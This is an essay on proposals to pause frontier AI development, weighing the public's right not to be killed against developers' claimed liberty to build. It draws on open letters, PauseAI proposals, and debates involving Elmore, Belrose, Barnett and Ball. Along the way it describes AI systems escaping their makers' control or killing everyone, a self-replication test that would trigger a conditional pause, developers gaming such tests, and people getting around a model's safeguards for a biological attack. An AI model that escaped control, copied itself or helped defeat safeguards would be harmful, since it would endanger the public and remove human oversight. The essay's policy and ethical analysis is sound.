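# Whether AI developers have a right to build dangerous AI, and whether the public's right not to be killed should decide when to pause

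## What a pause on AI development is, and what kinds of rights are in dispute

A pause on AI development is a halt to developing AI systems more capable than today's, either for a set time or until a condition is met. The proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Only a handful of companies build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. People who call for a pause fear that these companies will build a system that they cannot control or that helps others make weapons, and that very many people, or in the worst case everyone, will die as a result.

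Most arguments about a pause concern its effects, such as whether governments could enforce one, whether researchers would use the time well, and whether less careful rivals would catch up. Others concern rights. Some campaigners hold that developers have no right to build systems that might kill people, and that the public's right not to be killed should settle whether work stops and when it resumes. Their opponents reply that nobody needs permission to build until someone shows harm, that a pause with no stated conditions for ending it is unfair to developers, or that delay and unregulated rivals would lead to more deaths. Some of the disagreement arises because both sides use the words "pause" and "right" loosely.

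### What stops, who stops, and what ends it

Proposals to pause AI development differ in which work stops, who has to stop it, and what ends the pause. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published on 22 March 2023, brought the idea to a wide public. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. (Training is the long computation that turns data into a working model.) The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included every key actor, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make any complying system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

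In the *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Institute, a think tank, explained that the pause would not stop AI research in general or the use of products already on the market. The amount of computation in a training run could serve as the measure of a system's power. The Institute also conceded that the coordination it wanted would take longer than six months, which makes the letter's answer to the third choice a little odd. The letter says that developers should build powerful systems only once there is good reason to think their effects will be positive and their risks manageable. That would be an exit condition, something that people must show or do before the paused work may resume. But the halt that the letter asked for was defined by time, and the request did not say that the work should stay stopped if nobody had written the protocols after six months.

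More than 30,000 people had signed the six-month pause letter by September 2023, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), but no general halt followed. In its *FLI Recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*, the Institute reported that the race had only accelerated and that no company had developed the shared protocols. In 2025 the Institute published another letter, this time calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Over 50,000 people signed it, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*.

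The campaign group PauseAI makes all three choices differently. Its proposal (PauseAI, 2024) would stop the training of any general AI system that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), that takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, or that its makers expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as software that recognizes cancer in images, would be exempt. Every member state of the United Nations would sign a treaty, and an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and deployments. The halt would last until people know how to build such systems safely and can keep them under democratic control. If the systems prove impossible to make safe, the halt would be permanent. A later version (PauseAI, 2025) adds the word "temporary" and replaces GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems",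 so the systems it covers would change as the technology advances.

A pause of this kind is indefinite. Matthew Barnett, who thinks a long halt is bad policy, defines an indefinite pause in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* as a restriction that has no fixed and predictable expiry date but need not last forever. The campaigner Holly Elmore also uses "pause" to mean an indefinite, worldwide halt in The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim proposes a moratorium on each type of dangerous model. Governments would relax these moratoriums one domain at a time, as safety experts came to agree that systems of that type were safe enough. *We're Not Ready* describes a stricter pause that would cover new chips and new algorithms as well as larger models. It would end when it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk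 of catastrophe, and start again before anyone went further. Repeating this process might take decades.

Most of these proposals call for governments to act together. Manheim doubts the value of a unilateral pause, in which one developer or country stops while others continue. He argues that nobody would believe the announcement without assurances, and that the pause would probably leave the race unchanged and give an advantage to the least responsible developers. PauseAI wants individual countries, above all the United States, to act immediately, but it accepts that no country will give up a competitive edge for long unless others do too. *Deconfusing Pauses* distinguishes a moratorium, which would need unprecedented international cooperation, from slowing AI down, which a single country can do to some extent through ordinary regulation.

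Under a conditional pause, work stops only when a system reaches a stated danger level, and resumes when the developer has shown that it can handle the danger. One illustration from 2023 used a system's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. If a model could do 80 percent of the subtasks with 80 percent reliability, its developer would have to stop until it could show that the associated risks would not arise. This approach gives safety researchers stronger models to study before the halt begins, and nobody has to give up anything they already do. But it depends on good tests, developers have more ways to game it than a flat ban, and the halt comes too late if the threshold is too high. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), supports a version in which a laboratory that cannot meet safety and testing requirements would have to stop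 training frontier models until it can.

### The debate of September 2023 and the letter of July 2026

Many of the arguments for and against a pause first appeared in September 2023, in a series of posts on the online forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. The EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)* collects these posts. Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Pause For Thought* (2023) and reported that every participant thought AI was dangerous, but that they could not agree on what a pause was.

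Alexander sorted positions on an AI pause into five groups. In a simple pause, companies would stop for a fixed period, such as six months. A surgical pause would start just before AI becomes dangerous and last as long as the leader's margin over its rivals allows. A regulatory pause would last until governments have an agency that can vet new models. People who expect AI to deceive regulators, or to be too dangerous even to test, favor a total stop. The fifth position is no pause at all.

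The 2023 letter had asked for a simple pause. Many participants had signed the letter, but Alexander writes that the organizers could not find anyone to argue for this kind of pause. Most people thought that the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so progress might jump when it ended, a problem called compute overhang. This objection is strongest against a short pause with a fixed end.

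By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies supported part of the case for a pause. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026, opened with signatures from 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies and had 1,324 when Simon Willison wrote about it on his blog a few days later. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and both companies endorsed the text. The letter's concern is that AI systems will soon do the research that produces the next AI systems, and that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control. It says competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately setting the pace.

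The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague. The letter does not specify what work should stop, who should stop it or under what condition it could resume, which are the three choices that define a pause. This let people with quite different aims sign. In statements that Mowshowitz collected, one OpenAI employee writes that the world may urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban, while another promises to fight any pause that lasts forever. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought that the letter played down the danger. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about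 whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, the authorities would close it immediately.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus at the end of July that progress may soon require a slowdown and that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Some laboratories halted parts of their own work that year, but a global pause like the one PauseAI wants remained a proposal.

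### Claim-rights and liberties

In a passage that Alexander quotes, Manheim concluded after the 2023 debate that the great majority of the differences were about predictions, not values. Those who expected researchers to succeed in making AI systems do what their makers intend opposed a pause. Predictions do explain much of the disagreement, but two people can agree that a system has a one in a hundred chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether anyone may build it. Better forecasts would not resolve their dispute if one thinks a large enough benefit can make up for the risk and the other thinks nobody may gamble with strangers' lives.

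The disagreement is about rights, a word with more than one meaning. A claim-right puts a duty on others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. A liberty to do something, which the encyclopedia calls a privilege, is only the absence of a duty not to do it.

An empty cinema seat, one of the encyclopedia's examples, shows the difference. If the seats are unreserved, you have a liberty to sit in any empty one, but nobody has a duty to keep it free for you, so a customer who takes it first does you no wrong. If the seats are numbered and your ticket says 14F, you have a claim-right to that seat, and everyone else has a duty to leave it to you. A stranger has no liberty to take it, and wrongs you by sitting there and refusing to move. WordDisk's *Liberty rights*, which traces the distinction to the American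 jurist Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, gives the general rule that a person has a liberty to do something only if no one else has a claim-right against his doing it.

The right not to be killed is a claim-right, and hardly anyone disputes it. A "right to build" is harder to classify. Elmore complains that many people in technology assume a "right to build whatever they want", which could mean that developers have a liberty, so that a company does nothing wrong when it trains a more powerful model. It could also mean that developers have a claim-right, so that other people, including governments, have a duty not to stop them.

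If developers have only a liberty to build, a government that halts their work does not wrong them merely by doing so, just as the faster customer in the cinema does not wrong the slower one. The government may still need good reasons, but developers cannot complain that it has broken a duty to leave them free to build. If they have a claim-right, the government does owe them that duty, and it has to justify the halt to them.

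The ambiguity can mislead campaigners too. Proving that developers have no claim-right to build does not show that building is wrong, because an act can be innocent even if no one has a duty to allow it. If campaigners prove that building wrongs the public, they show that developers also lack the liberty to build. They still need a further argument that a government may use force to stop them, because many wrongs, such as breaking a promise to a friend, are legal.

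Liberties can also depend on permission. The encyclopedia's example is a driving license, which removes the holder's duty not to drive. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether training a frontier model is more like driving, which the state forbids until it has tested the driver, or more like painting one's own bedroom, which requires no permission.

### Infringing a right and violating it

Even a claim-right as serious as the right not to be killed may not settle every case in which it applies. Someone infringes a right by acting against it, and violates it only if they do so without sufficient justification. On this usage, infringements with sufficient justification are permissible.

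Rodin's *Justifying Harm* compares two cases of justified harm. In the first, the person harmed is a villain. The harm neither infringes nor violates any of his rights, so he has no complaint, and nobody owes him or his estate an apology or compensation. In the second, a rescue leaves an innocent bystander with painful bruises on his ribs. The rescuer acted rightly and did not violate the bystander's right, but he did infringe it, so the bystander has a complaint and the rescuer owes him something afterwards.

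Not every philosopher accepts this way of speaking. A critic in 3:16 AM's *On Permissible Killing* credits Judith Jarvis Thomson with the standard account, which he calls the "infringement model" because it allows someone to override a right when the good at stake is great enough to make that the lesser evil. He thinks the debate it started has reached a dead end. A rival account builds the exceptions into the right itself, so that there is no general right not to be killed, only a right not to be killed except in certain circumstances, and nothing can outweigh that narrower right. The two accounts often permit the same acts, but they differ over whether a person who suffers a justified harm has had a right overridden or never had a right against that harm.

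For AI, the distinction separates two defenses that are easy to confuse. A developer may say that building AI infringes nobody's right, because exposing people to a small chance of death is not the same as killing them. Or the developer may grant that it infringes the public's right but say that the expected benefits, such as cured diseases, justify it. Arguing that the benefits are large can persuade only someone who already accepts that benefits can justify such a risk. Even if the infringement is justified, the developer may still owe the people it exposed an apology or compensation, as in the bystander's case, and neither would be worth much to them if the AI killed them.

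The question is whether developing frontier AI violates the public's claim-right not to be killed, and whether that is enough to decide when work must stop and when it may resume. If the campaigners are right about the danger, developers are engaged in risk imposition, which means they expose other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs. Developers do not intend to kill anyone, so the campaigners need to show that imposing a risk of death can infringe the right not to be killed. They also need to show that the public has not consented to this risk, and that neither the benefits of AI nor the likelihood that someone else would build it justifies going ahead. It is also disputed whether campaigners must show all this before development stops, or developers must show the opposite before it continues.

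## The case that the public's right not to be killed comes first

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US after the letter calling for a six-month pause, bases her case for a pause on what developers owe the public. She told The Inside View in early 2024 that people who assume developers have a "right to build whatever they want" also assume that anyone who wants to stop them must first find a huge, compelling reason. Elmore thinks such a reason already exists, but she also thinks this order is wrong. She says governments should first tell the companies to stop, then find out whether the technology is safe, and only then let them carry on.

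In *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, a Future of Life Institute podcast episode from February 2024, Elmore argued that people who develop a dangerous technology should have to prove its safety to everyone it affects, which for AI means everyone on Earth. She said they owe the public "a reasonable guarantee of safety", and that the public does not have to give them a list of conditions for starting again.

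The phrase "right not to be killed" summarizes Elmore's position but is not her wording. The summary is fair, since when developers owe the public a duty, the public has a claim-right against them. It is slightly narrower than her view, because she also wants to prevent social upheaval that kills nobody.

### The argument in steps

Elmore does not set her argument out formally. A reconstruction might run as follows:

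1. People have a claim-right not to be killed.
2. Developing frontier AI exposes them to a real chance of death.
3. No liberty to build defeats their claim.
4. So the work must stop until developers have answered the danger.

The claims about the right and the liberty are moral, but the claim that development exposes people to a real chance of death is factual, and evidence could show that it is false. Someone could accept all of Elmore's moral views and still oppose a pause because they think the danger isn't real.

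Developers have no liberty to do what the public has a claim against, so a company that answers "we are free to build" assumes what it needs to prove. It has to argue instead that building infringes no right, or that the benefits justify the infringement.

For the argument to cover a risk of death as well as killing, the reconstruction needs another moral premise, that the right not to be killed includes a right not to have others impose a serious risk of death on you without good enough reason. Elmore takes this for granted. In Liron Shapira's podcast episode *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, from the summer of 2026, she says that people are at risk now and that this is intolerable, even if disaster is not the more likely outcome. Philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk can by itself wrong someone.

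Her position is strict but not absolute. A "reasonable" guarantee is less than a certainty. She told the Future of Life Institute that a mad dash to build advanced AI might be worth it if aliens were certain to arrive in a year and kill everyone. She would also feel much better about going ahead if humanity had first looked for a safe route and then voted to take the risk. But she claims that a company's wish to build AI, and its hopes for what AI will bring, do not justify exposing everyone to this danger.

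### Why Elmore would not wait for clearer danger

The argument leaves open when work should stop, because the systems people fear most do not exist yet. Defenders of a surgical pause, which would start just before AI becomes dangerous, think researchers should first learn what they can from stronger models. Elmore told The Inside View that this plan assumes knowledge nobody has. She compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake just before the edge. If people knew where the edge was, she says, they would already have solved much of the problem. Governments also move slowly, so campaigners have to ask early to get a pause in time.

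Elmore has a related objection to how companies do safety work. They build a more capable model and then test it for dangerous abilities, in steps they hope are small enough to catch problems in time. She points out that they still have to build a model before they know whether it is safe. The same is true of a conditional pause, because the test that would trigger the halt requires a finished or partly trained model. If building that model endangers the public, the company has imposed the risk before learning how large it is.

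Elmore grants that stronger models might teach safety researchers something useful. But she argues that nobody can time a halt well enough to get that benefit safely, and that some safety research, including theoretical work and the study of safer designs, does not require more capable systems. This is a good reason to stop well before the expected danger, but it does not show how long before. Someone who thinks the danger is decades away could accept her point about timing and still let work continue for now.

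She replies in the Shapira interview that companies that keep going a little closer to the edge will never find a moment to turn around, and that the only way to learn to stop is to stop now. If each new generation of models carried a 1 percent chance of catastrophe (an invented figure), a company could call each step tolerable. But the chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 generations would be 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. A company that judges one model at a time can therefore approve every model, even when hardly anyone would accept the combined risk.

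### How large the chance of death is

The factual step needs some evidence that the danger is real, and campaigners often cite the people who build the systems. When Elmore appeared on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson*, the host said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei tends to put the likelihood that AI "dooms humanity" at 25 percent, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, calls the chance big enough to take seriously. According to Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, several Anthropic employees wrote online in 2026 that the kinds of AI they were building could kill billions of people within the next few years.

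Researchers outside the companies are worried too, though their typical figures are lower. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about future AI advances in general, and 10 percent in a different group asked about humans failing to control advanced AI. Such an outcome cannot be more likely to come from loss of control alone than from all AI causes combined, so the higher answer suggests that the question's wording affects these numbers substantially.

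Elmore's own estimate is much higher. She told Shapira that she puts the chance of disaster at 50 to 60 percent, higher than she used to, although she does not really think in those terms. She puts the chance that humanity simply gets lucky at 15 to 20 percent.

None of these numbers measures exactly the risk that the argument depends on. "Doom" can mean that everyone dies or that people survive but lose control of their future, and the survey's question combined the two. Only the first clearly involves a right not to be killed. The estimates also cover AI development as a whole, over years or without any time limit, whereas a company decides whether to train a particular model. There could be a 25 percent chance that AI eventually dooms humanity but only a tiny chance that the next model does. Elmore's point about small steps is one way to connect these two risks, because the next model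 brings more dangerous ones closer even if it harms nobody itself.

The figures are also judgments that nobody can check against a record of past extinctions, which makes them weaker as measurements. But the argument does not require a precise number. If a 5 percent chance of killing everyone is enough to infringe people's rights, the conclusion is the same whether the true figure is 5 percent or 50.

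The computer scientist Cal Newport rejects the factual step. In his 2026 essay, he says that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI, although pursuing it can still do harm. If Newport is right, the companies are not exposing the public to death by superintelligence. Employees who believe they are doing so would still be acting badly, as would a person who pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes is loaded. A developer's high estimate of the risk is therefore strong evidence about how responsibly that developer is acting, but weaker evidence that the public is in danger.

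### How the argument differs from weighing costs and benefits

Many people who want a pause never mention rights. *Pausing AI is progress*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that a pause would avoid a potential catastrophe and give people time to build AI well, free from the market pressure to be first. This is a cost-benefit argument, so it would support not pausing if the results of a pause looked worse.

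A cost-benefit argument for a pause can easily turn into one against it, as the replies to a 2023 post by Elmore, collected in *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, show. Elmore had asked why people who expected AI to kill everyone were so unenthusiastic about stopping it. One commenter answered that the chance of extinction from AI that escapes its makers' control is nearer 5 percent than 95. He wrote that the expected value of a pause could be quite negative if heavy regulation barely reduced that chance and made permanent totalitarianism more likely. Others argued that AI might soon lengthen human lives, so delay could deny billions of people the chance of a treatment. These objections directly challenge a cost-benefit case, but a defender of the rights argument can grant that AI would have large benefits and still deny that developers are entitled to risk other people's lives to get them.

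An invented example shows the two approaches giving different advice. Suppose that training a certain model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive, and that if it goes well the model will lead to cures that save 20 million lives. The expected number of deaths is eight million and the expected number of lives saved is almost 20 million. Someone who counts only these lives should want the training to go ahead. On Elmore's argument it should stop, because the company would be exposing eight billion people to a chance of death that it has no right to impose on them. (A cost-benefit reasoner who also counts everyone who might be born in the future would probably agree with Elmore here, since extinction would prevent all those lives.)

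The advice can also differ in the other direction. Suppose that a new system would kill nobody but would put a hundred million people out of work within a year. A government might reasonably pause it because of that harm, but the right not to be killed would be irrelevant to the decision. Elmore would also want to pause such a system, so she needs another argument for pausing it.

A real disagreement of this sort came up in the Shapira interview. The White House had recently restricted Fable, a new model from Anthropic. Elmore welcomed the result, though she thought it odd to use export controls and rules about foreign users. Shapira supports PauseAI US and shares her fear of superintelligence, but he was reluctant to give Fable up because he thought it would probably help defenders of computer systems more than attackers. He said Anthropic had made a reckless gamble, but it seemed to have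 paid off, and he saw no reason to give up the benefits.

Elmore answered that a few quiet days after a release prove little, because someone could still get around the model's safeguards and use it for a biological attack. She compared the companies to a person who plays Russian roulette 50 times and survives. With one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, and the cylinder spun before every shot, about one player in 9,000 would survive, and that player would still have been reckless every time he pulled the trigger. Both Shapira and Elmore could be right, because his point is about what to do with a benefit that already exists, and hers is about whether anyone may take the next risk. By the end, Shapira had moved closer to her view, comparing stopping Fable to refusing to serve another drink to someone who might have been able to drive home safely.

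Elmore also argues from consequences when pressed on them. When the Future of Life Institute asked her whether a century-long pause would leave humanity without AI's help against pandemics or climate change, she replied that rushing to build AI would be more dangerous than those threats. She added that a powerful new technology tends to do harm before it does good, because there are more ways to damage a system than to improve it, and defenses take time. Better evidence could show that these predictions are wrong. Her claim about what developers owe the public would still stand in that case, but she would have to say how many deaths from other causes she would accept to uphold it.

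### The reactor analogy

Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, offered an analogy for the public's position in The Hill's *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial* (2023). He asks readers to imagine several giant companies racing to build fusion power plants, which promise almost unlimited clean energy. The prototypes work, but nobody can show they are safe. Thousands of scientists warn that the reactors might leak or explode, and that larger ones might ignite the atmosphere and destroy all life. Experts try but fail to rule this out, and the companies admit they cannot guarantee safety. Some reactors are already leaking. The companies keep building bigger ones, and one plans to sell a do-it-yourself kit. Aguirre asks whether readers would find this acceptable.

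Most people would say no without estimating the chance that the atmosphere ignites or weighing it against the value of the electricity. The analogy supports the rights argument because the reader wants construction to stop even though the benefits are enormous. It also puts the burden of proof on the companies. The campaigners have not shown that the reactors will explode, and it seems absurd to require them to.

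The analogy is less helpful on the factual step, because Aguirre stipulates the danger. Readers know that a reactor can leak and roughly what happens when it does. People disagree much more about how an AI system would kill everyone, and a skeptic like Newport would say the imaginary scientists have far better grounds for alarm than the real ones. Aguirre acknowledges part of the difference when he says AI will not itself explode, and he points to harms that had appeared by 2023, such as misinformation and biased systems. Those harms are real, but they are weak evidence for a danger on the scale of a burning atmosphere.

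Aguirre also asks for less than Elmore does. He would have developers prove that new systems are safe before deploying them, as the makers of drugs, cars and airplanes do. The government would keep a register of the largest AI experiments and have the power to trigger a pause. Elmore objects to building the systems at all before anyone knows how to make them safe. The reactor analogy supports her on this point better than it supports Aguirre, because a reactor that can ignite the atmosphere is dangerous as soon as it is switched on, whether or not it sells any power.

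### Blame for the people who build it

If developers wrong the public by exposing it to a risk of death, they are blameworthy even if no disaster follows. Elmore has increasingly applied this conclusion to individuals. In June 2025 she wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, a thread on the EA Forum, that effective altruists were afraid to go against AI companies and cared more about belonging to a technical elite than about what happens to the world. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry, also from 2025, urges campaigners to condemn the people who lead, staff, fund and lobby for AI companies, on the ground that they are "imposing these risks on all of us".

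The subtitle of Elmore's June 2026 essay "On callouts" says that hesitating to correct AI developers would sell out the world for their comfort. In another essay from that year, "Holly's basilisk", she imagines a disaster large enough to turn the world against AI but small enough to survive, after which the developers face trials modeled on those at Nuremberg. The defendants say that they broke no law, and the court replies that the Nuremberg defendants said the same. They also say that they had to build because China or a competitor would have done it otherwise. Elmore calls this plea "the Anthropic Defense" and thinks it would sound feeble in front of the victims. Someone who judges actions by their results has to take the plea more seriously, because a careful company that displaces a reckless one may leave the world safer.

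Shapira asked Elmore whether she would send people to prison for work that was legal when they did it. Elmore said prison would be a just punishment for people who knowingly put others at such a risk, but that it might be wiser to spare them in return for help in making the world safe. She wanted an international process and rejected vigilante justice. Shapira thought campaigners should get a law passed and seek punishment only for what people do after that.

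Her word "knowingly" fits an employee who believes the work could kill billions and does it anyway, but not a colleague who agrees with Newport that superintelligence is a fairy tale. It fits awkwardly with someone who joined a company because they expected to reduce the danger. So even if building frontier AI wrongs the public, the people who build it are not all equally to blame.

Telling people that someone is putting their lives at risk raises a further difficulty, because a person may ordinarily use force in self-defense. In 2026, after a man threw a firebomb at Altman's gate, a critic of the movement blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. Elmore told Shapira that the man had posted a few comments on the global group's public chat server but had never become a member. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Elmore's argument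 does not support private force, because one attacker cannot halt work that several large companies are doing in more than one country, and she asks for a treaty that elected governments would negotiate and enforce.

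## The case that developers may build unless harm is shown

In July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for government help in setting the pace of research. That request would be odd from a company that thought nobody may interfere with its work, so in endorsing the letter they were not claiming the "right to build" that Elmore complains of. In June, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, Anthropic had proposed a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional pause. The article treats this proposal as a throwaway response to a looming apocalypse.

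The companies offer a practical reason for building. Sam Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the only way he knew to make advanced AI do what people intend was to iterate, learn early, and minimize the number of things people must get right at the first attempt. That is a claim about what works, and evidence could show that it is false. Anthropic did clash with the US Department of War in early 2026, but according to the magazine Persuasion, the dispute was over restrictions on the use of AI, not permission to train models.

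People outside the companies are more open in defending a liberty to build. They appeal to the history of technology, the burden of proof on anyone who asks the state to use force, doubts about the danger, and the threat from a state strong enough to enforce a pause.

### Most technologies came first and the rules later

In the September 2023 debate, Elmore wrote that she wanted to "shift the burden of proof to its rightful place", meaning onto the companies. A commenter on her post asked what made this the rightful place. The commenter wrote that with virtually every earlier technology, society let inventors do more or less as they liked, waited until many people were using the invention, and restricted it once the harm was visible. The commenter's examples were the pesticide DDT, the industrial chemicals called PCBs, leaded gasoline and asbestos.

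The commenter granted that food and medicine are different, because companies need approval before they sell something completely new. But American drug makers have had to prove safety only since 1938, when Congress passed a law after a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, fatally poisoned more than 100 people. The requirement is therefore recent rather than universal, and it too came after people had been harmed. The commenter also could not think of any technology that had waited for a democratic vote. In a survey of 20 countries, more people called genetically modified food unsafe than safe in almost every country, despite a strong scientific consensus that it is safe.

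The commenter still favored targeted regulation of foreseeable harms once people understood the technology better, but doubted that OpenAI should have to prove that GPT-5, which did not yet exist, was safe before releasing it.

Others have since made similar arguments. Matthew Barnett finds it difficult to name one technology that society clearly regulates too little, so he expects campaigners to push the rules for AI past the best level. Dean Ball, the main staff writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in a December 2025 interview published by 80,000 Hours that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". He feared that early rules would lock society into a bad arrangement and bring about the future they were meant to prevent. In legal scholarship, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) defends restraint against the constant calls to "future proof"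 the law.

Elmore's defenders answered that a system's makers are best able to show that it is safe, and that they have a reason not to look for dangers if they can wait for someone else to prove the system dangerous. They added that Western countries already put the burden of proof on makers in much of ordinary life, since houses, bridges, electronics and children's toys all need certification and most countries license their engineers. The first commenter replied that those rules came after decades of experience with the products. A defender said that modern engineers are supposed to list the risks before they build, and that a company that ignores an obvious risk can already be liable for negligence.

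The commenter's own examples weaken the case. Leaded gasoline and asbestos injured very large numbers of people before governments acted, so they show how governments behaved, not that they were right. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* makes this point with PFAS, a family of long-lasting chemicals. A company suppressed the evidence of harm, and public research took decades to catch up. By then, the chemicals were in raincoats, food packaging, drinking water and people's blood. The essay also cites Jonathan Zittrain, who has compared AI to asbestos because it is extremely useful, invisibly embedded everywhere and very hard to remove. In the University at Buffalo's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025), the law professor Mark Bartholomew cites social media as a more recent warning against hesitation.

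All these technologies also left plenty of people alive to notice the damage and pass laws. Correcting mistakes afterwards can work when the mistakes are survivable, but it cannot work for the disaster that campaigners fear most. One commenter could think of only three past technologies that could seriously be said to threaten the whole species: nuclear weapons, some bioweapons research and perhaps the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer. The history of DDT and asbestos is therefore a good guide to how governments should treat an AI product that gives bad advice or displaces workers, but a poor guide to how they should treat a system that might kill everyone.

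Barnett has tried to close this gap by denying that AI is unique. He argues that farming would have looked to a tribe of hunter-gatherers like the end of everything that mattered, and for many tribes it was, but the world turned out to be larger than the tribe. He thinks the world is also larger than the human species and will include the AI systems people create. He expects those systems to live peacefully with humans, and says it would be a terrible tragedy if they did not. But his comparison does not help developers answer a complaint about rights, because a hunter-gatherer whom farmers killed for his land had a claim against them that the flourishing of later societies did not cancel.

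### Showing that AI is dangerous and showing that a system is safe

Another of Elmore's defenders thought it bizarre to ask for proof that AI differs from other technologies, and compared this to planning to transport dragons and demanding proof that they differ from other livestock. The skeptical commenter gave a good reply, which was that dragons are huge, fly and breathe fire, and anyone who points this out has met the burden of proof. The commenter thought most of the arguments about AI were still abstract.

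This led to the most useful proposal in the exchange, which was to split the burden of proof. Critics would have to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, and then each developer would have to show that its own system was safe. The defender who proposed this thought critics had already done their part, and cited surveys as evidence. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear physics could fairly ask why digging up and refining ore was dangerous. But once physicists had explained, nobody needed to wait for Hiroshima, or even the first test explosion, before asking weapons builders to show that an accident was unlikely.

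The skeptical commenter said this made sense, but thought it counted against a pause. An agency that vets each new model, as the Food and Drug Administration vets each new drug, asks developers about their particular systems. A general pause seems to require them to prove that AI in the abstract can be safe. A defender replied that the difference was mostly wording. If building is illegal until an agency has reviewed the evidence, it hardly matters whether people call the rule a license or a ban with exceptions. Another participant was happy to demand the abstract proof, since countries don't sign a separate treaty for each model of nuclear bomb.

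The defender is right about the wording only if the agency reviews a model before training. A drug company may invent and manufacture a new compound without showing that it is safe to sell, because a pill in a locked cabinet harms nobody. Elmore thinks a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous as soon as it exists, so she wants the review to happen earlier than it would under drug law. So people who accept the split burden can still disagree about when the public's exposure begins.

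The disagreement also depends on what counts as evidence that AI could be dangerous. Surveys of researchers measure opinions, but the skeptical commenter wanted concrete and foreseeable harms. In 2023 there was little evidence besides surveys, but there is more now.

### Who has to justify a moratorium

Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause in the same debate, wrote that the burden of proof falls on those who want a moratorium, since governments do not pause most new technologies. In her view, campaigners should call for such heavy-handed action only if its benefits would clearly and significantly outweigh its disadvantages.

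Belrose's claim is about what people must show before they ask a government to use force. The argument from history is about a different question, what inventors owe before they invent, so someone could agree with Belrose and still think developers are behaving badly.

Most of her essay lists costs. Safety researchers would have to test their ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4. She thinks something like this had already happened before 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and produced theories that, in her view, turned out to be mostly useless or misleading. Belrose also puts figures on compute overhang, the jump in progress that could follow a pause. If the performance of chips for a given price doubled every two and a half years, as it had from 2006 to 2021, it would be 16 times better after a decade and 256 times better after two. She considers a sudden jump far more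 dangerous than gradual progress. (She also expects work to move to less careful countries, a version of the claim that rivals would build anyway.)

The premise that governments rarely pause technologies is true of technologies in general. But the relevant precedents are the few technologies that many experts think could cause a catastrophe, such as nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons, and governments do not let just anyone build those.

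A defender of the rights argument would also reject Belrose's test. Police who stop a man about to fire a gun into a crowded street need some reason to think the gun is loaded, but they don't have to show that stopping him would do significantly more good than harm, because protecting people's rights is an ordinary job of government. In the same way, campaigners need evidence of danger before they ask a government to halt anyone's work, but that is a lighter burden than Belrose's. She wants them to prove that the whole policy would have good results, which nobody can do for a policy this large, and she asks for no similar proof from those who want development to continue.

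### Doubts about the danger

Campaigners cannot meet even the lighter burden if the danger is imaginary. Ball makes a careful case for doubt in *2023*, an essay he published, despite its title, in March 2026. He expects machines more intelligent than people, probably within a decade, but denies that intelligence would let them take over the world. He defines intelligence as the ability to find patterns in data, which he distinguishes from knowledge. He argues that a baby with an IQ of 1,000, raised by Aristotle in ancient Greece, would not grow up to invent all of modern science.

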